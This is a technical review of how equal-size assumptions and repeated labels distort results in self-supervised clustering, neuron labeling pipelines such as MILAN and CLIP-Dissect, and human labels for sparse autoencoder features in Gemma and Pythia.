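Batches of two classes are an extreme case, and the experiment did not include SwAV. The difficulty also appears with ordinary uneven data. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) shows this by training SimCLR on CIFAR subsets whose largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that prototype methods still perform much worse on uncurated images, though making the prototypes more diverse often helps.

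### Matching the prior to the data

If the uniform prior causes the problem, a better prior should reduce it. Assran and colleagues modified MSN to accept any prior and named the result PMSN (Prior Matching for Siamese Networks). Its loss is

(disagreement between views) + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ prior)

where p̄ is the average cluster assignment over the batch. With a uniform prior, this is the original MSN, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals the negative entropy plus a constant.

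They first tested this on an artificial dataset, made by putting a handwritten digit in the top left corner of each greyscale CIFAR-10 image. Digit frequencies were proportional to 1/√k for k from 1 to 10, so the most common digit appeared in about 20% of the images and the rarest in about 6%. The network had ten clusters. With a uniform prior, the network discarded the digits, and images with similar representations had different digits. When the prior matched the digit frequencies, images with similar representations had the same digit. A threefold difference in frequency was therefore enough for the uniform prior to remove an obvious property of the images from the representations, although the prior had a weight of 100 here, compared with 5 in the next experiment.

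In that experiment, which used iNaturalist, one version of PMSN received the true species frequencies but not the species of any individual image. Another received a power law, in which the frequency of cluster k is proportional to 1/k^0.25. With 8,142 clusters, the largest is then about 9.5 times the size of the smallest.

| Later task | Uniform prior | Power law | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
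| iNaturalist species | 29.1% | 30.1% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 59.4% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| Places205 scenes | 36.9% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Counting objects (Clevr) | 69.4% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| Distance (Clevr) | 56.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% |
| Distance (KITTI) | 68.2% | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The true frequencies improved every task, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The power law, a rough guess, gave smaller gains on five tasks and none on the sixth.

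The same power law did much more harm when the training data was ImageNet, where classes are about equal in size. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 22.0% on iNaturalist species, from 81.7% to 63.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.0% to 38.3% on scenes. Only one of the distance tasks improved, by 8.0 points. A balance constraint is therefore an assumption about class frequencies. It suits ImageNet because its makers collected similar numbers of images for each category, but an assumption of uneven classes can be wrong too.

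Another option is to keep the prior and even out the data. Assran and colleagues tried this by showing the network images of rare species more often, which requires knowing the species in each image. Accuracy on iNaturalist fell from 29.1% to 23.4%. They suspect the network saw too few different images, because rare species have few photographs and the same ones were shown repeatedly.

### Replacing exact totals with a penalty

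PMSN needs a list of frequencies, which is rarely available for unlabeled data. Another approach keeps equal sizes as the default but allows unequal sizes when the data support them. *P²OT* (Zhang, Ren and He, 2024) applies this approach to clustering itself, where the clusters are meant to match the true classes. P²OT, short for progressive partial optimal transport, changes SeLa's transport problem in two ways.

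The first change replaces the exact cluster totals with a penalty. All of each image's mass must still be assigned, but a cluster's share can differ from 1/K. The penalty is γ times the KL divergence between the actual cluster sizes and equal ones. Transport that uses penalties instead of fixed totals is called unbalanced.

All four images from the previous section fit cluster 1 best, some by only a small margin. For each pair of cluster sizes, the table shows the average loss of the best assignment, without the penalty and with it at three strengths.

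| Cluster sizes | Average loss | KL from equal sizes | Sum at γ = 0.1 | Sum at γ = 1 | Sum at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At γ = 0.1 the collapsed assignment has the lowest sum, and at γ = 2 the equal one does. At γ = 1, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the best sizes are 3 and 1. The images alone don't determine the right γ, so choosing it means deciding how much evidence it should take to outweigh the default.

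The second change is partial transport, which moves only a fraction ρ of the total mass. Early in training many of the network's predictions are wrong, and learning from all of them would reinforce the errors. The full problem is

minimise Σ Q_yi · (−log P_yi) + γ · KL(cluster totals ‖ ρ/K each)

where each image sends at most 1/N and the images together send exactly ρ. The solver favours images with confident predictions because they cost least to assign. The fraction ρ starts near 0.1, reaches about 0.36 halfway through training and ends at 1.

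A small trick makes this solvable by rescaling, as in Sinkhorn–Knopp. Zhang and colleagues add a virtual cluster that costs nothing to use and must receive exactly 1 − ρ. It absorbs the mass that the real clusters leave behind, and the solver discards it at the end. For the real clusters, the multiplier that corrects the total becomes

(target total / current total)^f, with f = γ/(γ + ε)

where ε is the smoothing parameter. Exact totals correspond to f = 1. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, f is 0.91, so a cluster with twice its target first gets a multiplier of 0.53 instead of 0.5.

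Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, starting from a network already trained with DINO. They used a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, ImageNet-R (200 classes of artistic and other renditions, with a ratio of 13), and 500 iNaturalist species (with a ratio of 111). The accuracies are averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

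| Cluster sizes | Images used | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | 500 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | All | 28.2% | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| Exactly equal | Growing share | 33.4% | 22.2% | 28.5% |
| Penalty | All | 35.9% | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| Penalty | Growing share | 38.2% | 25.9% | 32.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised accuracy by 7.7 points over exact totals. Rare classes gained least. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.4% on the most common 30% of classes, from 30.2% to 42.5% on the middle 40%, and only from 18.7% to 19.6% on the rarest 30%. This makes sense if equal sizes do harm mainly by splitting large classes and scattering their images across clusters that belong to other classes.

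Loosening the constraint too far brings collapse back. Zhang and colleagues also tried SLA, an older formulation that only sets an upper limit on each cluster, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 3.3%. Early in training, the method assigns only a small fraction of the mass, so all of it can fit in one cluster without exceeding the limit.

P²OT often beat other clustering methods by only a small margin. SCAN, which discourages uneven clusters with a similar penalty, reached 37.2% on the uneven CIFAR-100, only a point less than P²OT. SPICE's results show more about the effect of assuming equal-sized clusters. SPICE picks equal numbers of confident images for each cluster, and it beat P²OT by 68.0% to 61.9% on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100, though it took about seven times as long to train. Its accuracy on the uneven version was 6.7%.

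### What newer methods still have to assume

P²OT needs the true number of classes but not their sizes, and its penalty still pulls clusters towards equal sizes. The same is true of *PROTOCOL* (Xue, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which extends the approach to data with several views of each item, such as pictures of one animal from different cameras. Adding the transport step to a basic version of the system raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 72.2% to 87.6% when the rarest digit was a tenth as common as the most common one. When the rarest digit was half as common, accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 98.0%.

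Chiang, Pan and Lin (2026), in *CARROT*, group the nodes of a network, such as researchers linked by joint papers, without knowing the number of clusters. They set only a generous upper limit of 50. Their method uses semi-relaxed transport, which assigns every node fully but penalizes unequal cluster sizes rather than forbidding them. The penalty is much weaker than in P²OT. With f at 1/3, a cluster at twice its target size first gets a multiplier of 0.79.

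A second term in the loss, the competition loss, rewards concentrating the nodes in fewer clusters, and the method periodically removes clusters that have become very small. Relaxing the totals was not enough without the competition loss in a test on a network of 34,493 physicists in five fields, one of which contains half of them. The full method found 6.3 clusters on average, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.80. This index measures agreement about which pairs belong together, and is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Without the competition loss, all 50 clusters remained and the index was 0.09.

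Restoring exact totals gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.10, but this comparison exaggerates the harm of balance, because 50 equal clusters would split all five fields even if the fields were the same size. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the index can be too generous to methods that favour large classes. A second measure, normalised mutual information, fell less sharply, from 0.72 to 0.45.

Equal sizes can also be a goal rather than an assumption that the underlying classes are equally common, for example when a company divides deliveries among drivers. *BalLOT* (2025) uses optimal transport for k-means with equal-sized clusters. *UniPROT* (2026) selects a few examples to represent a dataset and gives them equal weight. On uneven image collections, classifiers built from these examples did better on rare classes than those built from examples with unequal weights.

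Assuming equal-sized clusters is riskier when the clusters have names. Models that match images with text can sort unlabeled photographs by class name and then train on their own guesses. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that existing methods assume that all classes are equally common when making these guesses, although the true counts are unavailable in practice. These methods then give some images of a common class the name of a rare one, and training pulls the representations of those images towards the wrong name.

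## Vision neurons that were all labeled "text"

One of the clearest published cases of a single label covering much of a network comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) labeled 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder and compared their pipeline with an older one, MILAN. MILAN labeled 168 of the 512 neurons (33%) "text".

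Even if MILAN had given each of the other 344 neurons a unique label, the label information would be only 9 − (168/512) log₂ 168 ≈ 6.6 bits, out of a possible 9. For the same neurons, the newer GPT-4V pipeline used the word "text" about 50 times, while MILAN used it more than 175 times. The GPT-4V pipeline used "people" fewer than 30 times, and MILAN used it more than 50 times. The GPT-4V labels also contained far more distinct words and far more words that occurred only once.

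### How the two pipelines write a label

MILAN dates from 2022, before language models wrote most labels. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, first paid workers to describe what about 20,000 neurons in seven vision networks respond to. Each worker saw a neuron's 15 most activating images, with the active regions highlighted, and summed up those regions in one sentence. Three workers described each neuron, which gave 60,000 descriptions. None of the seven networks was CLIP. To label a new neuron, MILAN then works in three steps:

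1. It finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron fires.
2. A captioning model, trained on the workers' descriptions, proposes 50 labels for those regions.
3. A formula with a penalty for common labels picks one of the 50.

The pipeline of Hoang and colleagues needs no training. It relies on GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images:

1. It takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most, from a set of one million web images.
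2. It keeps the 36 that are most alike, as measured by another CLIP model.
3. It shrinks them into a grid and asks GPT-4V what they have in common.

In early trials GPT-4V sometimes gave useless answers, such as "this image features a variety of objects in different settings". Showing it examples of good answers would have required sending extra images with every request, which would have cost much more. Hoang and colleagues instead listed the useless answers in the prompt as examples of bad ones, which reduced the problem somewhat. GPT-4V also tended to refuse when the images had no single thing in common, which was one reason they kept only similar images.

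The comparison doesn't show why the newer labels were more varied, because GPT-4V is a much stronger model than MILAN's captioner, its prompt discouraged vague answers, and its images were more alike. Choosing similar images may also make labels too narrow. If a neuron fires on menus, street signs and book covers, the 36 most similar images might all be menus, and the label "menus" would leave out the signs and covers. Paulo and colleagues' explainers had a similar problem when they were given only the strongest examples.

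### Was "text" wrong?

CLIP does respond to writing. Hernandez and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model trained on images and text classified an apple as an iPod because "iPod" was written on it.

For many of the neurons that MILAN labeled "text", GPT-4V named the specific word the neuron fires on. For others it named the kind of text, such as text from video games. If those labels are right, "text" was true of these neurons but too coarse, as in label collapse. Other neurons may respond to writing in general, in which case "text" is the best label. Hoang and colleagues don't say how many of the 168 neurons belong to each group.

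The label "text" may also be false for some of these neurons. Web images often contain logos and slogans, so a neuron that responds to sports merchandise could have writing in most of its top images without responding to the writing. The GPT-4V pipeline labeled one CLIP neuron "nfl team merchandise". To check that label, Hoang and colleagues generated images of NFL merchandise and of close alternatives, such as tennis merchandise. When they paired each NFL image with each alternative, the neuron responded more strongly to the NFL image in 98.4% of pairs. The same check could show which of MILAN's "text" labels are false, but they published scores only for their own labels.

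A coarse label can still be enough for choosing which neurons to delete. Hernandez and colleagues trained a small image classifier on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. They then tested it on images with randomly chosen names in the corner, and its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had MILAN labels that mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these neurons, starting with the ones that mattered least on ordinary images, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. MILAN labeled one text neuron "words and letters", although it responded specifically to the words "airline" and "truck", so a label this general wouldn't help anyone find out which words had misled the classifier.

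### The penalty on common labels

The result is surprising because Hernandez and colleagues designed MILAN to avoid generic labels. MILAN's formula is a weighted form of pointwise mutual information (PMI):

score = log p(label | images) − λ log p(label)

Here p(label | images) is the probability that a person would give this label to the neuron's images, and p(label) is the probability that a person would give it to an arbitrary neuron. Subtracting log p(label) favours rare labels, and λ sets how strongly.

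At λ = 0, the formula picks the label that is most probable given the images. At λ = 1, it is ordinary PMI. By Bayes' rule, p(label | images)/p(label) equals p(images | label)/p(images), so ordinary PMI picks the label that makes the images most probable, however improbable that label was beforehand.

The table is for an invented neuron that fires on printed menus. The last four columns show p(label | images)/p(label)^λ, which ranks the labels in the same order as the score.

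| Label | Probability given the images | Probability for any neuron | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| "menu lettering" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20 |
| "barcode" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 100 |

With no penalty, "text" scores highest, and at λ = 0.5 "menu lettering" does. At λ = 1, "barcode" scores highest because its probability given the images, though only 1%, is 100 times its usual probability. Too strong a penalty therefore produces rare, false labels. In this example, "menu lettering" scores highest only when λ is between about 0.31 and 0.65.

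MILAN uses λ = 0.2, and "text" still scores highest in the example at that value. Hernandez and colleagues chose a weak penalty because a full one also lowers the scores of ordinary words such as "the", which makes the labels ungrammatical. At this setting, a label 1,000 times as common as another is penalised by only a factor of 4. The penalty also applies only to the 50 labels the captioning model proposes, so it can't recover a specific label that isn't among them.

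The penalty helped somewhat. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's labels with the workers' descriptions on four networks, using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The scores were between 0.27 and 0.34 without the penalty and between 0.31 and 0.38 with it. But the labels were still repetitive. In a larger set of tests, MILAN generated 51,585 labels using only 1,002 different words, while the workers' descriptions contained about 4,600.

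Another weakness is that MILAN estimates p(label) from the workers' descriptions of neurons in other networks. Labeling 167 CLIP neurons "text" doesn't change that estimate, so the penalty for "text" is the same for the 168th neuron as for the first. The formula penalizes labels that are common in people's descriptions, which may not be the ones MILAN is repeating in the network it is labeling.

The captioning model probably can't read either. It processes images with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a task that seldom requires telling one written word from another. If the model can't tell a menu from a street sign by their words, no value of λ will make its labels more specific.

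### A penalty based on the layer

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the same formula but estimates p(label) from the layer being labeled. It chooses each label from a fixed list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP estimates the probability that each word describes each image. Multiplying a word's probabilities over a neuron's top images gives p(label | images), and averaging this over all the neurons in the layer gives p(label). A word that fits many neurons in the layer therefore receives a larger penalty.

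This brings the formula closer to label information. If every neuron has one definite label and p(label) is the share of neurons with that label, the average PMI equals the label information. With λ = 1, dividing by p(label) is also the same, up to a constant, as the first row rescaling in the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm used for balanced clustering. But CLIP-Dissect rescales only once and doesn't require labels to be used equally often, so it can still repeat them.

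Oikarinen and Weng tried two versions of the formula. The simpler one, WPMI, uses a neuron's top 28 images and λ = 0.6. The other, SoftWPMI, allows for doubt about which images represent the neuron. It gives the top image a 0.998 probability of belonging to the neuron's set, decreasing to 0.97 for the 100th image and 0 for the rest. If m(x) is this probability for image x, then

p(label | images) = product over all images of [1 + m(x) · (p(label | x) − 1)]

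SoftWPMI uses λ = 1, the setting that produced "barcode" in the example, but it has some protection against labels that fit badly. Each factor in the product is at least 1 − m(x), even for a word that doesn't match the image at all. A word that fits none of the neurons therefore gets nearly the same tiny product for each of them. Dividing by the layer's average gives about 1, so the score is about 0. WPMI has no such minimum, so with λ = 1 a word that fits every neuron badly could still get a high score for the neuron it fits least badly.

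Oikarinen and Weng compared scoring rules on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each neuron stands for a known class, so they could mark each label right or wrong. CLIP-Dissect took each label from the 1,000 class names, using four sets of images.

| Scoring rule | Accuracy with ImageNet images | Average over four image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 10.4% |
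| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% |

Cosine similarity compares the neuron's activations with CLIP's scores over all the images. Rank reorder checks whether the neuron and CLIP put the images in the same order.

SoftWPMI did best, but this doesn't show that its penalty on common labels was the reason. Rank reorder has no such penalty, yet it beat WPMI, which has one. When the method chose from 20,000 words instead, WPMI's labels were slightly closer in meaning to the class names than rank reorder's (average similarity 0.448 versus 0.426). The table doesn't compare different values of λ.

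The test also favours a penalty on shared labels, because each class name is correct for exactly one output neuron. Similarly, ImageNet's classes are about equal in size, which favours equal-sized clusters. But in a hidden layer, the same label may well be correct for several neurons.

CLIP-Dissect's labels were more informative than MILAN's in hidden layers. In one test, Oikarinen and Weng took the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's classification of an image, and guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. They were right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 2.3% with MILAN's.

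*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) tested neuron labels by generating images from each label and measuring how often the neuron responded more strongly to them than to ordinary images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and MILAN 0.44, where 0.5 is chance. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues note that such labels are hard to turn into pictures, which probably explains part of MILAN's low score.

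CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives neurons labels that are too specific. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that was probably detecting stripes, and "underwater" to one that was probably detecting blue. Oikarinen and Weng attribute this to CLIP's difficulty in separating a pattern from the objects that usually have it.

### Eight bedrooms and seven restaurants

CLIP-Dissect can also give the same label to several neurons. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a layer of 64 neurons in a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets. It produced only 22 different labels, and labeled eight neurons "bedroom", seven "restaurants" and six "bathroom".

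Some repetition is natural, since a network with 64 neurons and ten kinds of scene may well have several neurons for bedrooms. To check the labels, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each one and showed the results to the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activated the labeled neuron.

Only two of the eight "bedroom" neurons passed. Five of the others responded to fewer than 10% of the bedroom pictures, including one that responded to 4% of them but to 98% of street scenes. None of the seven "restaurants" neurons passed, and six responded less often to restaurants than to the images for other labels. Most of these repeated labels were therefore false, not just too general.

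Dalal and colleagues also tested two other pipelines. One gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in activating and non-activating images and prompted it for concepts that distinguished the two sets. The other, Concept Induction, used logical reasoning to find a suitable category among about two million derived from Wikipedia. The table leaves out neurons that never fired.

| Pipeline | Neurons tested | Different labels | Neurons with a confirmed label |
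|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 22 | 27 |
| Concept Induction | 50 | 46 | 20 |

GPT-4 used almost as few different labels as CLIP-Dissect, but more than three times as many of its labels were confirmed. Concept Induction rarely repeated a label, yet 30 of its 50 labels failed, including "manhole, left_arm" and "spatula, nuts". So the number of different labels was a poor guide to how many were true. The comparison isn't quite fair to CLIP-Dissect, because the other two pipelines had lists of objects that people had identified in the images.

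Even the count of different labels is misleading. GPT-4 labeled ten neurons "Kitchen", "Kitchen Scene" or "Kitchen Scenario", which count as three labels though they mean the same thing. Broad labels also pass the test too easily, because it doesn't measure how often a neuron responds to images that don't fit the label. CLIP-Dissect's label "dining" passed for a neuron that responded to 93% of dining pictures but also to 74% of other pictures.

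CLIP-Dissect labeled one neuron "mississauga", after a city in Canada. The neuron responded to 30% of the pictures of Mississauga and 57% of the other pictures. A strong penalty can produce rare, false labels like this one, although Dalal and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty caused it.

### Labelers from 2026

By 2026, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect were mainly baselines for newer methods. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response to them is the label's score. The language model then sees the earlier labels with their scores and proposes another, for a total of ten rounds. On the CoSy test with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect 0.87. Describe-and-Dissect, a 2025 method that captions cropped parts of images, scored 0.85. Zaigrajew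 and colleagues blame the cropping for overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures".

LINE also suggests a more general label at the end, but keeps it only if the neuron responds to it more strongly. For one neuron, it suggested "table-based exercise" but kept "weightlifting". LINE handles each neuron separately, so it has no penalty for repeating a label. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't report how often its labels repeat.

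*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports how many different labels its explainer generated. The paper labeled 200 features from an SAE trained on a CLIP model, and the explainer generated three labels for each feature. When the researchers gave it only activating images, an average of 390 of the 600 labels were different. They then added contrastive images, which look similar to the activating ones but activate the feature less than average, and prompted the explainer to name what was present only in the activating images. The number rose to 529.

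The labels also became more accurate. Bouanani and colleagues measured how well each feature's activity matched the presence of its label in images, as judged by another model. The match improved significantly for all but one of the explainers, by over 18% in the best case. Contrastive images might help with CLIP's text neurons too. If a neuron fires on menus and the contrastive images show street signs, the label "text" doesn't distinguish the two sets.

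Their method for choosing a final label from a list can also go too far. It represents each image as a vector of length 1 and subtracts from each activating image what it shares with its contrastive partner:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

Here x⁺ is the activating image, x⁻ is the contrastive one, and γ sets how much to subtract. For one feature that fires on elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction (γ = 1) removed what elephants share with other animals, and the method labeled the feature "elephant_tree", the name of a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "african_elephant".

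The same thing happened with close-up photographs of skin, where the activating and contrastive images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, so it removes most of the useful information too. The correlation between the features' activity and their labels was 20.0% for an older method with no subtraction, 25.3% with γ = 0.5 and 21.6% with γ = 1. The differences are uncertain because the standard errors were about 2.5 points, but a moderate setting gave the highest correlation, as it did best in the invented example with λ.

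## One label for 101 language-model features

In the best-documented case of a repeated label in language models, people wrote the labels, whereas a machine wrote MILAN's "text" labels. McCann counted the labels in a set of 722 human-labeled SAE features, which McCann calls the largest public collection of its kind. The features come from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and Pythia 70M, a much smaller research model. The researchers who labeled them used only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covers 101 features, or 14%.

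In all, 593 features (82.1%) share their label with at least one other feature, and 11 labels cover 291 of them. Of the 235 labels, 129 are each used for only one feature.

The table lists eight of the fifteen most common labels. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3.

| Label | Features | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 18 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 15 |
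| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 6 |
| "plural NPs" (noun phrases) | 19 | 7 |
| "plural inanimate nouns" | 19 | 9 |
| "singular animate nouns" | 18 | 10 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 |
| "he" | 9 | 1 |

### Where the missing bits go

Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are enough to choose among about seven equally likely features.

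Gemma's labels give 61.8% of the bits needed to identify a feature, and Pythia's give 80.9%. A label narrows the options to the equivalent of about ten candidates for a Gemma feature and three for a Pythia feature. McCann attributes the difference largely to the collection having more Gemma features about the same few concepts.

The paper's counts don't add up. McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which makes 746 rather than 722. Whatever labels the other 24 had, the label information for all 746 features would be between about 6.5 and 6.8 bits, so they could not change the result much.

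McCann doesn't break down the missing 2.85 bits, but a short calculation separates two causes. With N features and k labels,

missing bits = log₂(N/k) + (log₂ k − label information)

The first term is the uncertainty from having too few labels. With 235 labels for 722 features, the average label covers 3.07 features, so log₂ 3.07 bits of uncertainty would remain even if every label covered the same number of features. The second term is the uncertainty added by using the labels unequally.

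| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Needed to identify a feature | 9.50 |
| Lost by having only 235 labels | −1.62 |
| Lost by using them unequally | −1.23 |
| Label information | 6.65 |

Forcing equal use of the labels could therefore recover only 1.23 of the 2.85 bits. It would also mean cutting "plural nouns" from 101 features to three or four and adding at least two features to each of the 129 labels that have one. At least 258 features would have to move to labels that the researchers had thought right for only one feature.

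New labels could recover more. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 missing bits, and the 11 most common labels, which cover 291 features, together account for 2.07. Giving each of these features its own accurate label would recover all 2.07 bits without changing any other label, but whether such labels exist depends on what the features do.

### Features chosen for their grammar

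The labels come from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who were trying to find the features that a model uses for a particular task. They call such a set of features, with the connections between them, a circuit. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The boy near the teacher" with "has" and "The boys near the teacher" with "have". They found each circuit in four steps:

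1. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.
2. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the feature took the value it has in the other sentence.
3. They kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold, which they set high enough to leave a manageable number.
4. They labeled those features by hand, according to what each one fires on or what it makes the model predict.

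This procedure favours features that are sensitive to the difference between singular and plural, so the 722 labeled features are far from a random sample. The SAEs had about 1.9 million features, of which roughly one in 2,600 was labeled.

The second task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers wanted to find and delete the features that detect gender, which would explain "she" and "he". The researchers also labeled two smaller circuits, one for continuing numbered sequences and one for predicting the word "to".

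The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, and the thirteen about number cover 307 features. Marks and colleagues don't explicitly say that every labeled feature came from a circuit, but they describe the labels in their code repository as mainly for the script that draws the circuits. "Plural nouns" is therefore common in this collection largely because the researchers were looking for features that respond to plurals. The 101 features are weak evidence of how often the label would occur in a whole network.

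The purpose of the labels probably encouraged repetition too, because shared names are helpful in a circuit diagram when features play the same role. Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. They also asked machine-learning researchers from outside the project to describe some of the Pythia features, and these annotators often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. An annotator has to pay attention to grammar to notice "plural nouns", so the label isn't a vague default like "text".

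### Whether sharper labels existed

Whether the 101 features should share a label depends on whether more specific labels would also have been true. The annotators' notes suggest that they would have been for some features. One "plural nouns" feature has a note about algebra contexts, another about scientific contexts, and another about multiple languages. According to other notes, the feature helps predict "are" or "were".

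But only 70 of the 722 features have notes, and McCann doesn't report how many of those carry the label "plural nouns". In 39 of the notes, McCann found hedging words such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except", and takes them as evidence that the label doesn't fully describe the feature. That is reasonable, but an incomplete label isn't always too broad. A note that begins "includes" may mean that the label is too narrow, and one annotator was unsure whether a pattern was real. The researchers also labeled 36 features "plural animate nouns" and 19 "plural inanimate nouns", so they may have considered such restrictions for many of the 101 features and found that none applied.

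McCann points out that features in different layers are distinct by definition, since each SAE is specific to its layer. But they can still do the same job, as when a feature passes from one layer to the next almost unchanged. Anyone looking up a feature usually knows its layer and component. For a "plural nouns" feature, this location could supply up to log₂ 18 = 4.2 of the 6.7 bits that the label leaves open. For the fifteen most common labels together, it could supply up to 1.4 of the 2.85 missing bits. As much as half of the ambiguity that McCann measures may therefore be about where a feature is rather than what it does.

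Differences in location can't explain all the repeated labels. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 sites, an average of five or six per site, and all ten "she" features are at the same site. Of the 106 labels that cover more than one feature, 46 cover features in only one layer. In these cases, either the SAE has learned several features for one concept or the labels omit a difference between the features.

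### When two features are the same

SAEs often learn several features for one concept. The simplest way this happens is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as with base64. Another is absorption, for which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on numerical quantities. Once the SAE has separate features for dates and percentages, the general feature may stop firing on those, so the label "numbers" would seem right but no longer be quite accurate.

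Kim and colleagues found a pair like this in Gemma 2 9B. One feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's label was accurate, and an expert noticed the odd boundary only when comparing the two. Three experts each used an interactive tool to classify all 16,384 features in the SAE, inspecting about a hundred themselves and leaving the rest to a classifier. They put only 57, 18 and 42 features in such arbitrary splits. The true number may be higher, because on a set of 233 features that one author checked separately, each expert's results included only 23–44% of the arbitrary splits.

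The number of features a concept gets also depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests this by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that reduces the smaller SAE's error in reconstructing the model's activity adds new information, while one that increases the error repeats information the SAE already represents. Larger SAEs have features of both kinds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that even SAEs of the same size differ when they start from different random weights. So Gemma has no fixed number of plural-noun features that a good set of labels should match.

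*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both concepts and features as sets of inputs, which need not correspond one-to-one. In its example, three features fire on tigers, and the third also fires on cars. The label "tiger" is correct for the first two but incomplete for the third.

Comparing two features directly is harder than it sounds, because a feature has both a condition for firing and an effect on the model. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures of similarity:

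- Decoder similarity compares the directions that the two features add to the model's activity. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- Activation similarity compares when and how strongly the features fire. It is 1 if their strengths are always proportional and 0 if they never fire together.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each feature is removed.

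Direction similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. If the rest of the model acts as a linear function, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the similarity of the two directions' effects on the output. In that case, two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if each would have the same effect on the output when it fired.

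*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features in an SAE for Pythia 160M, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In the test data they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, yet their decoder similarity was 0.74. Adding either feature's direction where neither feature was active made the model more likely to produce the same target word, by about the same amount. Across the model's outputs, the two sets of effects had a similarity of 0.94.

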